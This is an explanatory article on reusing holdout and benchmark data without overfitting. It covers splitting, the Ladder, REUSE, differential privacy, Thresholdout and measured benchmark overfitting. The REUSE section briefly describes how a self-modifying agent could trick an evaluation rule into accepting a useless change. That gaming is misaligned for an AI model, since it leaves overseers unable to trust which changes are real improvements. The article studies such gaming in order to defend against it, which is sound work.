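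Neufeld and colleagues used a regression tree, which divides the data into regions with similar outcomes, to compare several methods on simulated data with 200 rows. Splitting by row sometimes left a region with no data for the final estimate, so its confidence interval was infinitely wide. Thinning avoided this because every row contributed to both stages. Another method explored with some added randomness, then used all the original data for the final estimate, corrected as in carving. For the same quality of exploration, it gave shorter intervals than splitting or thinning, but it needs a new calculation for each selection rule.

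### How much splitting wastes

Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues (2016) defend simple splitting in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*. They show that splitting combined with the bootstrap gives valid results without assuming that the regression model is correct. They also acknowledge that splitting makes inference more accurate and robust but can make predictions worse.

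Splitting can still be reasonable despite the proof that it is inadmissible, because the better test requires a model of the data and a precise selection rule. An analyst who chose her hypothesis after looking at charts and talking to colleagues can't say which other datasets would have led her to it. Neufeld and colleagues make the same point about corrections that depend on the selection rule, and consider them poorly suited to unrecorded exploration. Splitting needs only independent observations and a confirmation half that nobody has looked at. So when people do the exploring, they have no practical way to use most of the power that splitting loses relative to carving.

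The dependence of the result on a random split is harder to defend. An analyst can avoid the worst abuse, which is to try several splits and report the best, by having someone else make the split before she starts. But a different split might still have given a different result. Repeated splitting reduces this dependence, but a computer has to redo the selection for every split. A person can't, because once she has explored one half, almost any new random split will put some of the rows she has seen into the confirmation half. She therefore has to choose between using her own judgement to select analyses and getting a result that hardly depends on the split.

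### One choice, not a sequence

Suppose an analyst tests her hypothesis on the confirmation half and finds nothing, but notices that the effect looks stronger among women. She would need fresh data to test that idea.

Carving doesn't change this, because its first answer already uses the full dataset. A valid second answer would have to account for the first answer and how it led her to the second question. The method in the 2016 bootstrap paper handles several selection steps, but each must be a defined procedure rather than a person's reaction to a result. Each further correction can also use up information and widen the intervals.

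Thinning can produce more than two pieces, so an analyst could keep a fresh piece for each later question. However, she would lose as much precision as if she had split the rows into the same number of parts.

The organiser of a public leaderboard doesn't know how entrants use their scores to choose their next submissions, so she can't correct for those choices. Splitting the data across hundreds of rounds would leave too little in each piece.

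## Reusing one holdout set by restricting the feedback it gives

A leaderboard organiser can control how much information she releases, though not what entrants do with their scores. If she releases very little, an entrant can respond in only a limited number of ways, and the union bound can cover all of them. She can then use the whole holdout set for every analysis instead of splitting it.

### Counting the possible feedback histories

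Suppose an analyst submits a model, learns only whether its accuracy on the holdout set is above 85%, and then builds another model. The holdout data can influence the new model only through that answer, so there are only two models she could build, one after a "yes" and one after a "no". Neither of the two depends on which data points are in the holdout set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each. The union bound then gives a bound that holds for both, and therefore for whichever one she builds.

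Dwork and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the feedback so far could have taken N different forms, and each analysis it could lead to would be misleading on at most a fraction β of samples. Then the analysis the analyst runs is misleading with probability at most N·β. For the analyst with 20 possible second questions and β = 5%, this limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. But β shrinks exponentially as the holdout set grows, so a large enough holdout set can compensate for a very large N.

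The organiser only needs to count the possible feedback histories, not list the questions that the data might have prompted. She can count them because she decides what feedback to give.

Suppose the analyst submits k models in turn and gets a yes-or-no answer about each. There is one possible first model, two possible second models, four possible third models, and so on, which makes 2ᵏ − 1 in total. The union bound gives

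P(any of them is off by τ or more) ≤ 2·(2ᵏ − 1)·exp(−2τ²n).

Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving for n gives approximately

n = (k·ln 2 + ln(2/β)) / (2τ²).

For 50 analyses with τ = 0.02 and β = 0.05, this is (34.66 + 3.69)/0.0008, or about 48,000 data points. Splitting the data requires 475,000 points for the same tolerance, and testing 50 models fixed in advance requires 9,500.

This method needs less data than splitting, but it gives the analyst less feedback. With splitting, she sees each model's score before she builds the next, but here she sees only a yes or a no. The organiser can publish all 50 scores once the search is over, and each will be within 2 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. If anyone then uses those scores to design a 51st model, the guarantee doesn't cover that model.

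### More detailed feedback

The same calculation works for feedback with more than two possible values. Each answer with L possible values multiplies the number of possible histories by L and adds ln L/(2τ²) to the required sample size. The table shows the total required sample size for 50 analyses with τ = 0.02 and β = 0.05.

| Feedback after each analysis | Data points needed |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 48,000 |
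| Score rounded to a whole percentage point | 287,000 |
| Exact score, with a new piece of data each time | 475,000 |
| Exact score, with the same data each time | 840,000 |

Each fresh piece of data needs ln(2k/β)/(2τ²) points, so reusing one holdout set takes fewer points only if each answer has fewer than about 2k/β possible values, which is 2,000 in this example. An exact score on a large holdout set has far more possible values than that.

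Whatever the feedback, the required sample still grows in proportion to k. Each yes-or-no answer requires about 870 points at this tolerance, compared with 9,500 for a fresh piece, but the total is still impractical for thousands of answers. In the simulation with random labels, the analyst in effect asked 10,000 yes-or-no questions about 10,000 holdout points. The formula then gives a margin of 59 percentage points, which is too wide to protect against her false score of 63%.

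### When most answers are "no improvement"

The number of possible sequences of answers falls sharply if nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose the organiser tells the analyst only whether each model beats the best so far, and stops answering after five improvements. Before the 50th model, about 2.1 million sequences are possible, compared with 563 trillion if any sequence can occur. The required sample falls from 48,000 to about 25,500.

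A sequence of k answers with at most b improvements can occur in roughly kᵇ ways, so the holdout set needs about b·ln k/(2τ²) points, plus a small term for the failure probability. The required size depends much more on the number of improvements than on the number of analyses. With a limit of five improvements, 1,000 analyses need about 48,000 points. Without the limit, that many points would be enough for only about 50 analyses with yes-or-no answers, and 1,000 would need 871,000.

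SparseValidate, a procedure by Dwork and colleagues, uses this count for checks of any kind. The analyst works freely on her training data and submits yes-or-no tests to run on the holdout set, such as "Is this model's holdout accuracy more than 5 points below its training accuracy?" A "yes" signals overfitting. The procedure stops after m tests or B "yes" answers, whichever comes first. A test that would give a false alarm on a fresh sample with probability β gives one under this procedure with probability at most mᴮ·β.

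The tests can involve more than averages. For example, an analyst who has sorted her customers into groups could test whether the same method finds similar groups in the holdout set. But SparseValidate only reports that a result has failed. It doesn't give her a corrected estimate, and Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate dataset for that.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where entrants expect to see a score. The organiser chooses a step size η, say 1 percentage point, and treats each submission as follows:

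1. She calculates its score on the holdout set.
2. If the score beats the best one on display by more than η, she displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise she displays the old best score again.

An entrant sees the same number whether her model scores slightly better or much worse than her previous best, so she can't use the small chance differences in score that the majority-vote attack depends on.

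The displayed score can rise only about 1/η times, because each rise is at least about η and the score can't exceed 100%. A history is therefore fully described by when the rises happened and which values they reached. For k submissions there are at most (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) such histories. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each possible submission gives

P(leaderboard error > ε + η) ≤ e·(4k/η)^(1/η + 2)·exp(−2ε²n),

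where the leaderboard error is the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the displayed score and the true score of the best model submitted so far.

A smaller step η makes the display more precise but lets it rise more times, which increases the number of possible histories. With the best choice of η, the error is at most of the order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Halving this bound takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for models fixed in advance.

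The guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With 10,000 holdout points and 1,000 submissions, the formula gives a margin of about 16 percentage points at 95% confidence, while the majority-vote attack inflates an ordinary leaderboard's score by only 10 percentage points. The Ladder's advantage appears when there are very many submissions. With 100,000, the attack inflates the ordinary score by 49 percentage points, but the Ladder's margin grows only to about 18. Using a million holdout points would reduce the margin for 1,000 submissions to about 3.5 percentage points.

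Blum and Hardt could prove such a strong guarantee only because they don't require an accurate score for every model. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can use a holdout set of n examples to accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen queries. The Ladder avoids this limit by tracking only the best score so far.

In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) used a randomised version to reduce the error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). At the new rate, halving the error takes between five and six times as much data. He also showed that any further improvement would bring progress on the general problem of answering adaptive queries, where researchers had been stuck for years. The best known lower bound on the error is of the order n^(−1/2), so nobody knows how much further a leaderboard could reduce it.

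Entrants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts, because each account has its own history. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a sample size for the Ladder that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which removes the need to assume that nobody has a second account.

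### The Ladder in practice

Because a single step size that suits a whole competition is hard to choose, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own. It accepts a new submission if its score beats the best so far by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the point-by-point differences between the two submissions. With n = 10,000 holdout points, the step is about 0.2 percentage points if the submissions disagree on 4% of the points, and about 0.7 if they disagree on half. This version can therefore compare similar models more finely. The theorem doesn't cover it, and Blum and Hardt describe it as primarily heuristic.

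They tried it against the majority-vote attack with 4,000 simulated labels, adapting the attack to use only lists that set a new record. The final score was no further from the truth than the best of the random lists would be by chance. Each record makes the next one less likely, so k random lists set only about log k records, which leaves the attacker very few lists to combine.

They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the few swaps in the top ten were between submissions too close to separate statistically. Little overfitting had occurred in this competition, so the test can't show that the Ladder would have prevented any. It does suggest that hiding small improvements would do little harm to entrants in an ordinary competition.

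Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter version for AI agents that do machine learning research. It returns only one bit, "improved" or "not improved". They calculate a separate error bound for each record-setting model. The first model always counts as a record, so the number of ways to reach the j-th record is the number of ways to place the next j − 1 records among the later queries.

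With 50 queries, at most 7 improvements and n = 5,000, the first record has one possible history and an error bound of 2.4 percentage points, while the seventh has about 14 million possible histories and a bound of 4.7 points. All seven bounds hold together with 95% confidence. Splitting the same data into 50 pieces of 100 would give a margin of 19.5 points, but it would cover all 50 models, not just the record-setters. For classifiers whose accuracy is well away from 50%, a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's can narrow the one-bit bounds by up to about half.

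### REUSE: testing changes to self-improving agents

An AI agent that repeatedly modifies itself needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. REUSE, a rule by Sun and colleagues, reports only which change it accepted, if any. In each round, the agent proposes K changes, and REUSE compares each changed version with the current one on a fixed set of evaluation tasks. It counts only the tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails. If a change is useless, the new version should win no more than half of these, so a large enough majority of wins is evidence of improvement. If several changes pass this test, REUSE accepts the one with the largest gain.

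The rule sets the standard of evidence by counting histories. Suppose the agent has reached round t and REUSE has accepted p changes. Those acceptances could have fallen in C(t−1, p) different sets of rounds, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each time, REUSE could have accepted any of K changes, so there are C(t−1, p)·Kᵖ possible histories. Each comparison in round t then receives an error budget of

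δ = α·wₜ·vₚ / (C(t−1, p)·Kᵖ⁺¹).

Here α is the allowed probability of error over the whole run, usually 5%. The weights wₜ = 1/(t(t+1)) and vₚ = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) divide α among rounds and numbers of acceptances so that the total never exceeds α. The factor of K accounts for choosing among the changes in the current round. With probability at least 1 − α, every change that REUSE accepts is a real improvement, however the agent comes up with its proposals.

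Sun and colleagues also ran REUSE in their 200-round classifier experiment. The table compares REUSE with the two rules described earlier (the simple one is called best-of-K here) and with an uncorrected test at the 5% level. The results are from 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples.

| Rule | Changes accepted per run | False changes, all runs | Final improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
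| Uncorrected test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| Bonferroni-style | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points |

REUSE matched the final performance of best-of-K with a quarter as many changes and no false ones. Best-of-K's score on the reused examples overstated its final improvement by 0.43 points, compared with 0.05 for REUSE. With 10,000 examples, best-of-K still made 71 false changes and REUSE made none, but both improved accuracy by 7.2 points. The false changes therefore did little damage to the final classifier here. They would matter more to someone who needed to know that each change was safe to keep.

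The large advantage over the Bonferroni-style rule at 2,000 examples probably comes from screening proposals before testing them, rather than from counting histories. Sun and colleagues had REUSE screen proposals on a separate development set of 20,000 examples and send only the most promising to the evaluation set. In a follow-up with ten new runs, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run, which kept the number of possible histories small. By the formula above, a fourth test after two acceptances requires a result about 4 standard errors above zero, much the same as under the Bonferroni-style rule. If REUSE had tested one proposal in every round, it would have required about 6.5 standard errors by round 100.

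Sun and colleagues also tried a version that tests one proposal in every round. It made no false changes either, but with 2,000 examples it accepted only 1.0 change per run, fewer than the Bonferroni-style rule. With 10,000 examples it accepted 3.3, about half as many as that rule. So the guarantee leads to fewer accepted changes when an agent consults the evaluation set often, though a good development set can make up for much of that loss.

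To check whether the evaluation set was still needed, they weakened the screening by using only 500 development examples. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine useless changes that reached it and accepted 47 good ones. When they accepted every change that passed the screening, without the final test, six false changes got through. The final classifiers were about equally good with and without the test.

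REUSE also calculates a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement. In the ten follow-up runs, this minimum averaged 0.74 points, far below the average real improvement of 6.4 points.

Some of this caution is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that for a broad class of rules, the standard of evidence must rise with the number of accepted changes at nearly the rate REUSE uses. Otherwise an agent could cause a false acceptance by attaching a useless random component to each small real improvement. The rule would tend to accept the proposals whose random components happened to suit the evaluation set. The agent could then submit a change made up only of those components, which would look like a large improvement. The proof uses scores that can take many values, so it doesn't establish the result for every pass-or-fail test.

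### Leaderboards with several criteria

The Ladder protects a holdout set because records are rare when there is only one ranking. Many benchmarks now report results on several tasks, and users weigh them differently. Suppose three models are submitted in turn. The first scores 90% on maths and 10% on coding, the second scores 60% on both, and the third scores 10% on maths and 90% on coding. The second becomes the best model for users who weigh the two tasks equally, and the third becomes the best for users who care only about coding. Each model sets a record for some users, so a leaderboard that serves all of them has to release new information each time.

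Allouah and Duchi work out how large a test set must be when users can choose any weights. The set must be large enough to track the best score among k adaptively submitted models for every weighting a user requests, with a fixed tolerance and failure probability. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size grows in proportion to log k. But if the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k, the size grows in proportion to √k, the same rate as for answering k arbitrary adaptive queries. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but makes √k about 32 times as large.

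The number of models that can each become the best in turn, by a clear margin and under some weighting, grows exponentially with the number of criteria. An attacker can therefore plan a sequence of submissions that each set a record, which forces the leaderboard to publish their scores. She adjusts each model slightly so that its score also reveals the answer to a query of her choice, then uses that answer to choose the next query. Announcing only the winner's name doesn't prevent this, because she can compare a model with a carefully chosen rival several times and work out the score from who wins. Limiting the weights does help. If users can rank models only by one criterion at a time, the required sample size reaches the order of √k only when the number of criteria is roughly proportional to k.

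Allouah and Duchi ran a router attack on four language model benchmarks. For each benchmark, the table compares the results from a leaderboard that published only record scores with those from one that published results task by task. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | False winners, single score | False winners, several criteria |
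|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |
| Average | 49% | 95% |

The published scores were also less accurate with several criteria. In the worst tenth of trials, the gap between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions reached at least 8.4 percentage points, averaged over the four benchmarks, compared with 4.1 points for a single score.

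The leaderboard with the 49% rate published only records, but it had no minimum step, so even a tiny improvement counted. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than 0.5 percentage points on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 56% to 8% with a single score, but only from 93% to 67% with several criteria. Larger steps reduced the rate further, but they also hid real improvements, which eventually made the published scores less accurate.

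These results weaken Blum and Hardt's suggestion that reused benchmarks stay reliable because developers respond only to clear improvements. That explanation may hold for a single accuracy score but not for a table of ten tasks. But Allouah and Duchi built their routers to exploit the leaderboard. To find out how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check whether the resulting gains persist on fresh data.

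## Reusing one holdout set by adding noise to its answers

Restricting feedback protects a holdout set because it leaves few possible feedback histories. That doesn't help an analyst who needs a detailed score for every model, since each exact score has thousands of possible values. But an organiser can give detailed scores if she adds a small random error to each one. A noisy score has just as many possible values, but it depends much less on which data points are in the holdout set. To work out how much noise to add, researchers used a definition from the study of privacy.

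### Differential privacy

Computer scientists introduced differential privacy in 2006 so that organisations could publish statistics about a group without revealing any one person's data. The definition compares datasets that differ in a single data point. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets S and S′ and every set of outcomes O,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O].

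With ε = 0.01, replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 1%, so someone who sees the outcome learns almost nothing about that record. A looser version of the definition adds a tiny probability δ to the right-hand side.

Suppose a holdout set has 10,000 points. Replacing one of them changes a model's accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Before reporting the accuracy, the organiser adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. If the noise has an average size of 1 percentage point, the reported score is differentially private with ε = 0.01.

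### Why private answers prevent overfitting

An analyst overfits when the answers lead her to choose queries that suit the particular points in the holdout set. If no single point has much effect on the answers, they can't cause her to overfit much. To see this, suppose she sees some private answers and then chooses a new query. Let x be one of the holdout points and x′ a new point from the same population.

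1. Replace x with x′ in the holdout set. The result is an equally typical holdout set, and x is now a fresh point that played no part in the answers.
2. The replacement changes the probability that she chooses any particular query by a factor of at most e^ε.
3. On average, then, her query's value at a holdout point is at most e^ε times its value at a fresh point.

Query values lie between 0 and 1, so the holdout average of the analyst's query exceeds its population average by at most e^ε − 1 on average, which is about ε when ε is small. With ε = 0.01, overfitting raises a score by at most about 1 percentage point on average.

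Specialists already knew this result informally, but it allows an occasional large error, which matters when an analyst asks many queries. Dwork and colleagues proved a stronger version in 2014, which they call a transfer theorem. If an ε-differentially private procedure chooses a query, with ε ≤ τ/2 and n ≥ 12·ln(4/β)/τ², then the query's holdout average is within τ of its population value with probability at least 1 − β. For τ = 0.02 and β = 0.05, this requires about 131,000 data points, compared with 4,600 for a query fixed in advance.

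Two properties make the theorem work for a sequence of analyses:

- **Post-processing.** Nothing the analyst does with a private answer can make it less private, as long as she has no other access to the holdout data. She can run a program on the answers or follow a hunch. Either way, her method of choosing the next query is itself differentially private, so the transfer theorem applies to it.
- **Composition.** Several private answers are still private when taken together, though less so. The values of ε add up, so k answers have a total of at most kε. If the organiser accepts a small δ, the total grows only in proportion to √k, because the small leaks partly cancel.

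Earlier theories also linked accuracy on new data to stability, which means that a procedure's output changes little when one data point changes. But their definitions of stability lacked these two properties, so they could not cover an analyst who chooses each analysis based on earlier answers.

In their 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues connected this approach to counting feedback histories. When feedback can take N forms, the chance of a misleading result is at most N times what it would be on fresh data. A private answer has a similar limit, however many values it can take. For the score with 1 point of noise, the chance is at most 24 times the fresh-data chance, plus one in a million. An exact score on the same 10,000 data points can take 10,001 values, so its limit under the counting rule is 10,001 times the fresh-data chance. The two limits can be combined, so an organiser could give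 noisy scores for some queries and yes-or-no answers for others.

### Why noise reduces the cost from k to √k

In the sign example, the analyst asks for the means of d useless attributes and combines their signs into one weighted sum, which gives an expected false signal of √(2d/(πn)). Suppose the organiser adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to each mean. The signs now depend partly on the noise, which is unrelated to the sample, and the expected false signal falls to

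√(2d/(πn)) / √(1 + ns²).

With d = 10,000, keeping the false signal below 0.1 takes about 637,000 data points without noise and about 16,000 with noise of s = 0.05.

When the noise is much larger than the sampling error, the false signal is close to 0.8·√d/(ns). More noise reduces the false signal but makes each answer less accurate. If the organiser wants both errors to be about τ, she sets s close to τ, and the number of points she needs is roughly proportional to √d/τ² instead of d/τ².

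The analyst could try to remove the noise by asking the same question many times and averaging the answers. The organiser must therefore count every repeat as a query and choose the noise level based on the total number of queries she will allow.

Dwork and colleagues proved in 2014 that this kind of method can answer any k adaptively chosen queries with a sample of order √k/τ^2.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), by Raef Bassily and colleagues, improved this to √k/τ² and extended the guarantee to queries other than averages. Jung and colleagues later reduced the extra data needed to guarantee a very small failure probability, and Yuval Dagan and Gil Kur removed another logarithmic factor by using noise that never exceeds a fixed size.

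### Thresholdout

An analyst often has a training set that she can study freely, and needs the holdout set only to check whether her results hold up. Thresholdout, the algorithm in the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, adds noise to these checks. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and the algorithm handles each query as follows:

1. It computes the query's average on the training set and on the holdout set.
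2. It compares the difference between them with T plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average with noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In step 3, the analyst receives a number she could have computed herself and learns only that the two averages are close. The noise in the threshold stops her from determining the holdout average with queries that fall just above or below T. Most of the privacy loss comes from step 4, so the number of queries can grow exponentially with the holdout set's size n, provided that the number of queries that overfit grows more slowly than n².

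Dwork and colleagues tried Thresholdout in their random-label simulation, where a useless classifier scored 63% on the ordinary holdout set. They used a threshold of 0.04 and a tolerance of 0.01. Before noise is added, the training and holdout correlations differ by more than 0.04 for only about 50 of the 10,000 attributes. Thresholdout therefore returns the training correlation for nearly all of them, and the analyst in effect selects attributes using the training set alone.

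Her 500-attribute classifier would then score about 70% on the training set, by the same kind of calculation that explained the 63%, but close to 50% on the holdout set. The difference is far above the threshold, so Thresholdout returns a figure near 50%, and she learns that the classifier is useless. When the two accuracies are within 0.04 of each other, Thresholdout returns the training accuracy, which can be off by up to about 4 percentage points.

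In the version with 20 informative attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier. Each informative attribute's correlation with the label is about six standard deviations from zero, so these attributes rank first on the training set. A 500-attribute classifier would score about 71% on the training set, but Thresholdout would return a figure near the classifier's true accuracy of 52%. She would therefore keep the classifier that uses only the 20 informative attributes, which she would have discarded if she had used an ordinary holdout set.

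### EffectiveRounds

Splitting costs one piece per round of adaptivity, and the analyst has to know where each round begins. EffectiveRounds, from the 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues, removes this second requirement by using noisy checks to decide when to move to a fresh piece:

1. The organiser splits the data into r estimation pieces and one large detection set.
2. The algorithm answers each query with the plain average on the current estimation piece.
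3. Before releasing the answer, it makes a noisy comparison with the detection set.
4. If the two are close, it releases the answer.
5. If they are not, it releases a noisy answer from the detection set, discards the current piece and moves to the next.

The algorithm discards a piece only when an answer from it is noticeably wrong. An analyst who changes direction 50 times but overfits only three times would use up three pieces. In the worst case, she overfits in every round and the required sample grows in proportion to r·log m, as it does for splitting.

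However, the constants are much larger than for splitting. For ten rounds, 1,000 queries, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the published formula requires about 14 million data points. Each estimation piece needs only about 5,000, so nearly all the data go into the detection set.

### Slow algorithms and lower bounds

With enough computing time, an algorithm can answer many more queries. Private multiplicative weights, which Dwork and colleagues also use, keeps an estimated probability for every possible data point and answers queries from these estimates. It checks each answer against the sample, with noise added, and adjusts the estimates when the answer is wrong. The number of adjustments is limited regardless of the number of queries, so the sample required for k queries grows only with a power of log k.

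The sample also has to grow with the dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no attributes needed to describe a data point. Running time is a bigger obstacle because it grows in proportion to the number of possible data points. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible data points, or about 10³⁰.

Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman (2014) and Thomas Steinke and Ullman (2015) showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries from a sample of n points. In their attack, each possible data point has a secret key, and the adversary uses it to encrypt each query's value at that point. An efficient algorithm can then read a query's values only at the points in its own sample. Its answers gradually reveal which points those are, and the adversary can design queries for which that sample is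 misleading.

When the data have many more attributes than the number of queries k, the sample must grow with √k even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power. This holds without any cryptographic assumption. Both bounds assume an adversary who knows the true population, so an ordinary analyst may overfit much less.

Allouah and Duchi derive the √k penalty for leaderboards with many criteria from these results. For leaderboards with few criteria, they propose a noisy method called the Frontier Ladder, which stores a model's results only if they clearly improve the best score under some weighting of the criteria.

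### A nearly optimal method from 2026

The best lower bound on the number of data points needed to answer k queries was about √k/τ, while the noisy methods needed √k/τ². Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues almost closed this gap in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (November 2026). Their method needs about √k/τ + 1/τ² data points, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they verified the result in Lean, a proof-checking language.

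Earlier methods required the plain sample average to stay within τ of the population value for every query, which forces the total ε to be about τ. With n data points, the noise in each answer is about √k/(nε), so keeping it below τ takes about √k/τ² points. Gribelyuk and colleagues allow a larger ε, which reduces the noise but lets the plain averages drift from the population values. They correct the drift by weighting some data points slightly more than others.

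They prove that as long as the answers are private, some nearly equal set of weights gives accurate answers to all the queries. The algorithm doesn't know these weights, so it has to learn them:

1. It answers a query with a weighted average over one block of data.
2. It makes a noisy comparison between this answer and the answer from a second block.
3. If they disagree, it adjusts the weights in both blocks to bring the answers closer together.

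Each correction moves the weights closer to the accurate ones by at least a minimum amount, so only about 1/τ² corrections can occur, however many queries the analyst asks. The second block can also be overfitted, so a third block checks it, and so on. Each block needs about a quarter as many corrections as the one before. The last block always keeps equal weights and serves as a fixed reference for the others.

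The table compares the growth rates, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors. Here D is the dimension of the data.

| Method | Data needed for k adaptive queries |
|---|---|
| Exact averages from one sample | k/τ² |
| A fresh piece for each query | k/τ² |
| Noisy answers (2014) | √k/τ^2.5 |
| Noisy answers (2015) | √k/τ² |
| Noisy answers with learned weights (2026) | √k/τ + 1/τ² |
| Slow algorithm (2014) | √D/τ^3.5 |
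| Slow algorithm with learned weights (2026) | √D/τ² |
| Lower bound for any method | the smaller of √k/τ and √D/τ, plus 1/τ² |

For 10,000 queries with a margin of 1 percentage point, √k/τ² is one million, while √k/τ and 1/τ² are each 10,000. In practice the saving could be far smaller, because the factors left out of these expressions are large. The blocks must agree to within much less than the final margin. With four blocks and a margin of 10 points, neighbouring blocks have to agree to within about 0.6 points, which multiplies the 1/τ² term by 256. The paper doesn't give the sample size at which the method would start to beat splitting.

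### Noise and splitting compared in numbers

Growth rates only show which method is better eventually, and an organiser needs to know which to use with the data she has. Suppose she wants to answer 1,000 queries and be 95% confident that every answer is within 10 percentage points of the true value.

For Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues' theorem sets the noise level at σ = τ/(96·ln(4m/β)), which is about 0.000092 here. The holdout set then needs

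n = 2B/(σ·τ/8)

points. With a budget of B = 10, this is 20/(0.000092 × 0.0125), or about 17.3 million. The theorem also offers a second formula that grows with √B instead of B, but its constant is so large that it gives 849 million here. It becomes the better choice only when the budget reaches tens of thousands.

The table compares this with the other methods. The figures for Gaussian noise and Guess and Check come from formulas by Rogers and colleagues.

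| Method | Condition | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting by round | Ten rounds, known in advance | 5,300 |
| Guess and Check | At most ten failed guesses | 21,000, plus data for guessing |
| Gaussian noise on every answer | None | 103,000 |
| Splitting by query | None | 530,000 |
| EffectiveRounds | At most ten rounds, at unknown points | 14.3 million |
| Thresholdout | At most ten overfitted queries | 17.3 million, plus training data |

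If the organiser knows where the ten rounds begin, Thresholdout's theorem requires about 3,300 times as much data as splitting. If she knows nothing about the rounds and uses a fresh piece for every query, the theorem still requires about 33 times as much. With a budget of 10, Thresholdout's guarantee requires less data than using a fresh piece for every query only beyond about 32,000 queries, at which point both need about 23 million points.

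These figures describe what Dwork and colleagues could prove, but the algorithm seems to do far better in practice. Their simulations used only 10,000 holdout points and smaller parameters than the proof requires, and they say the proof's values are not meant for direct use. Rogers and colleagues tested Thresholdout with a margin of 10 points. With more than 5,000 data points, it answered all 40,000 queries they tried within that margin, although no theorem gave a useful guarantee at that size.

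Plain Gaussian noise does better in the table. By Rogers and colleagues' formula, noise with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points can protect 1,000 fully adaptive queries with about a fifth of the data that splitting by query needs. The two methods break even at about 70 queries, where both need about 28,000 data points. Reducing the margin from 10 percentage points to 2 leaves the break-even point at about 70 queries but raises the data needed there to about 700,000 points. Asking for 99.5% confidence instead of 95% raises the break-even point to about 450 queries, because the formula handles small failure probabilities poorly.

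Rogers and colleagues suggest that better proofs could reduce this penalty for higher confidence. Their limit on the typical (root-mean-square) error has less room for improvement. They designed an attack that combines the errors in earlier answers into one final query, and when they ran it on 5,000 data points, the typical error was within a factor of 2.5 of the limit even with 50,000 queries. The gap was much wider for Thresholdout, which leaves more room for a better proof or a better attack.

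Splitting the data by round tends to require less data than adding noise when an analysis has many queries but few rounds. The data needed for splitting grow with the number of rounds, while the data needed for noise grow with the square root of the number of queries, however those queries are divided into rounds. Knowing the number of rounds also lets an analyst calculate a concrete error bound before running the analysis, which is one reason Liu and colleagues built a tool to estimate that number.

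Guess and Check, the method that Rogers and colleagues recommend, uses noise without relying on a worst-case theorem about it. The organiser splits the data into a guess set and a holdout set, and each query goes through three steps:

1. Any method she likes, such as Gaussian noise or Thresholdout, uses the guess set to produce an answer and a margin of error.
2. If the answer is close enough to the holdout average to confirm the margin, she releases it.
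3. Otherwise she releases a rounded version of the holdout average, and later guesses have to pass a stricter check.

The guarantee comes from counting the feedback histories that the checks could have produced, so it holds even if the guesses are poor. Good guesses rarely fail the checks, which keeps the number of histories small. The table's figure of 21,000 assumes that all but ten guesses fall within 5 points of the holdout average.

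In Rogers and colleagues' experiments, Guess and Check did better than splitting when there were about 2,000 data points or more. In one run with 30,000 points, only 4 of 40,000 guesses failed, and the guaranteed margins were almost always within a factor of two of the actual error. But the researchers designed the sequence of queries themselves and tuned each method to it. Only about 200 of the 40,000 queries were hard adaptive ones, and these became rarer as the run went on. With an analyst who overfits more often, more guesses would fail and the margins would widen faster.

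## How much overfitting has been measured when benchmarks are reused

Worst-case proofs and deliberate attacks show how badly a reused test set can mislead people. To measure how much overfitting reuse usually causes, researchers take models developed with a reused test set and score them on fresh data. If a spam filter scores 90% on the reused emails and 84% on new ones, the 6-point drop may come from overfitting, from the new emails being harder to classify, or both.

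Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a drop into three parts:

- **Overfitting gap.** The score on the reused data minus the true accuracy on the population those data came from.
- **Change in the data.** The true accuracy on the old population minus the true accuracy on the population the new data came from.
- **Sampling error.** The true accuracy on the new population minus the score on the new sample.

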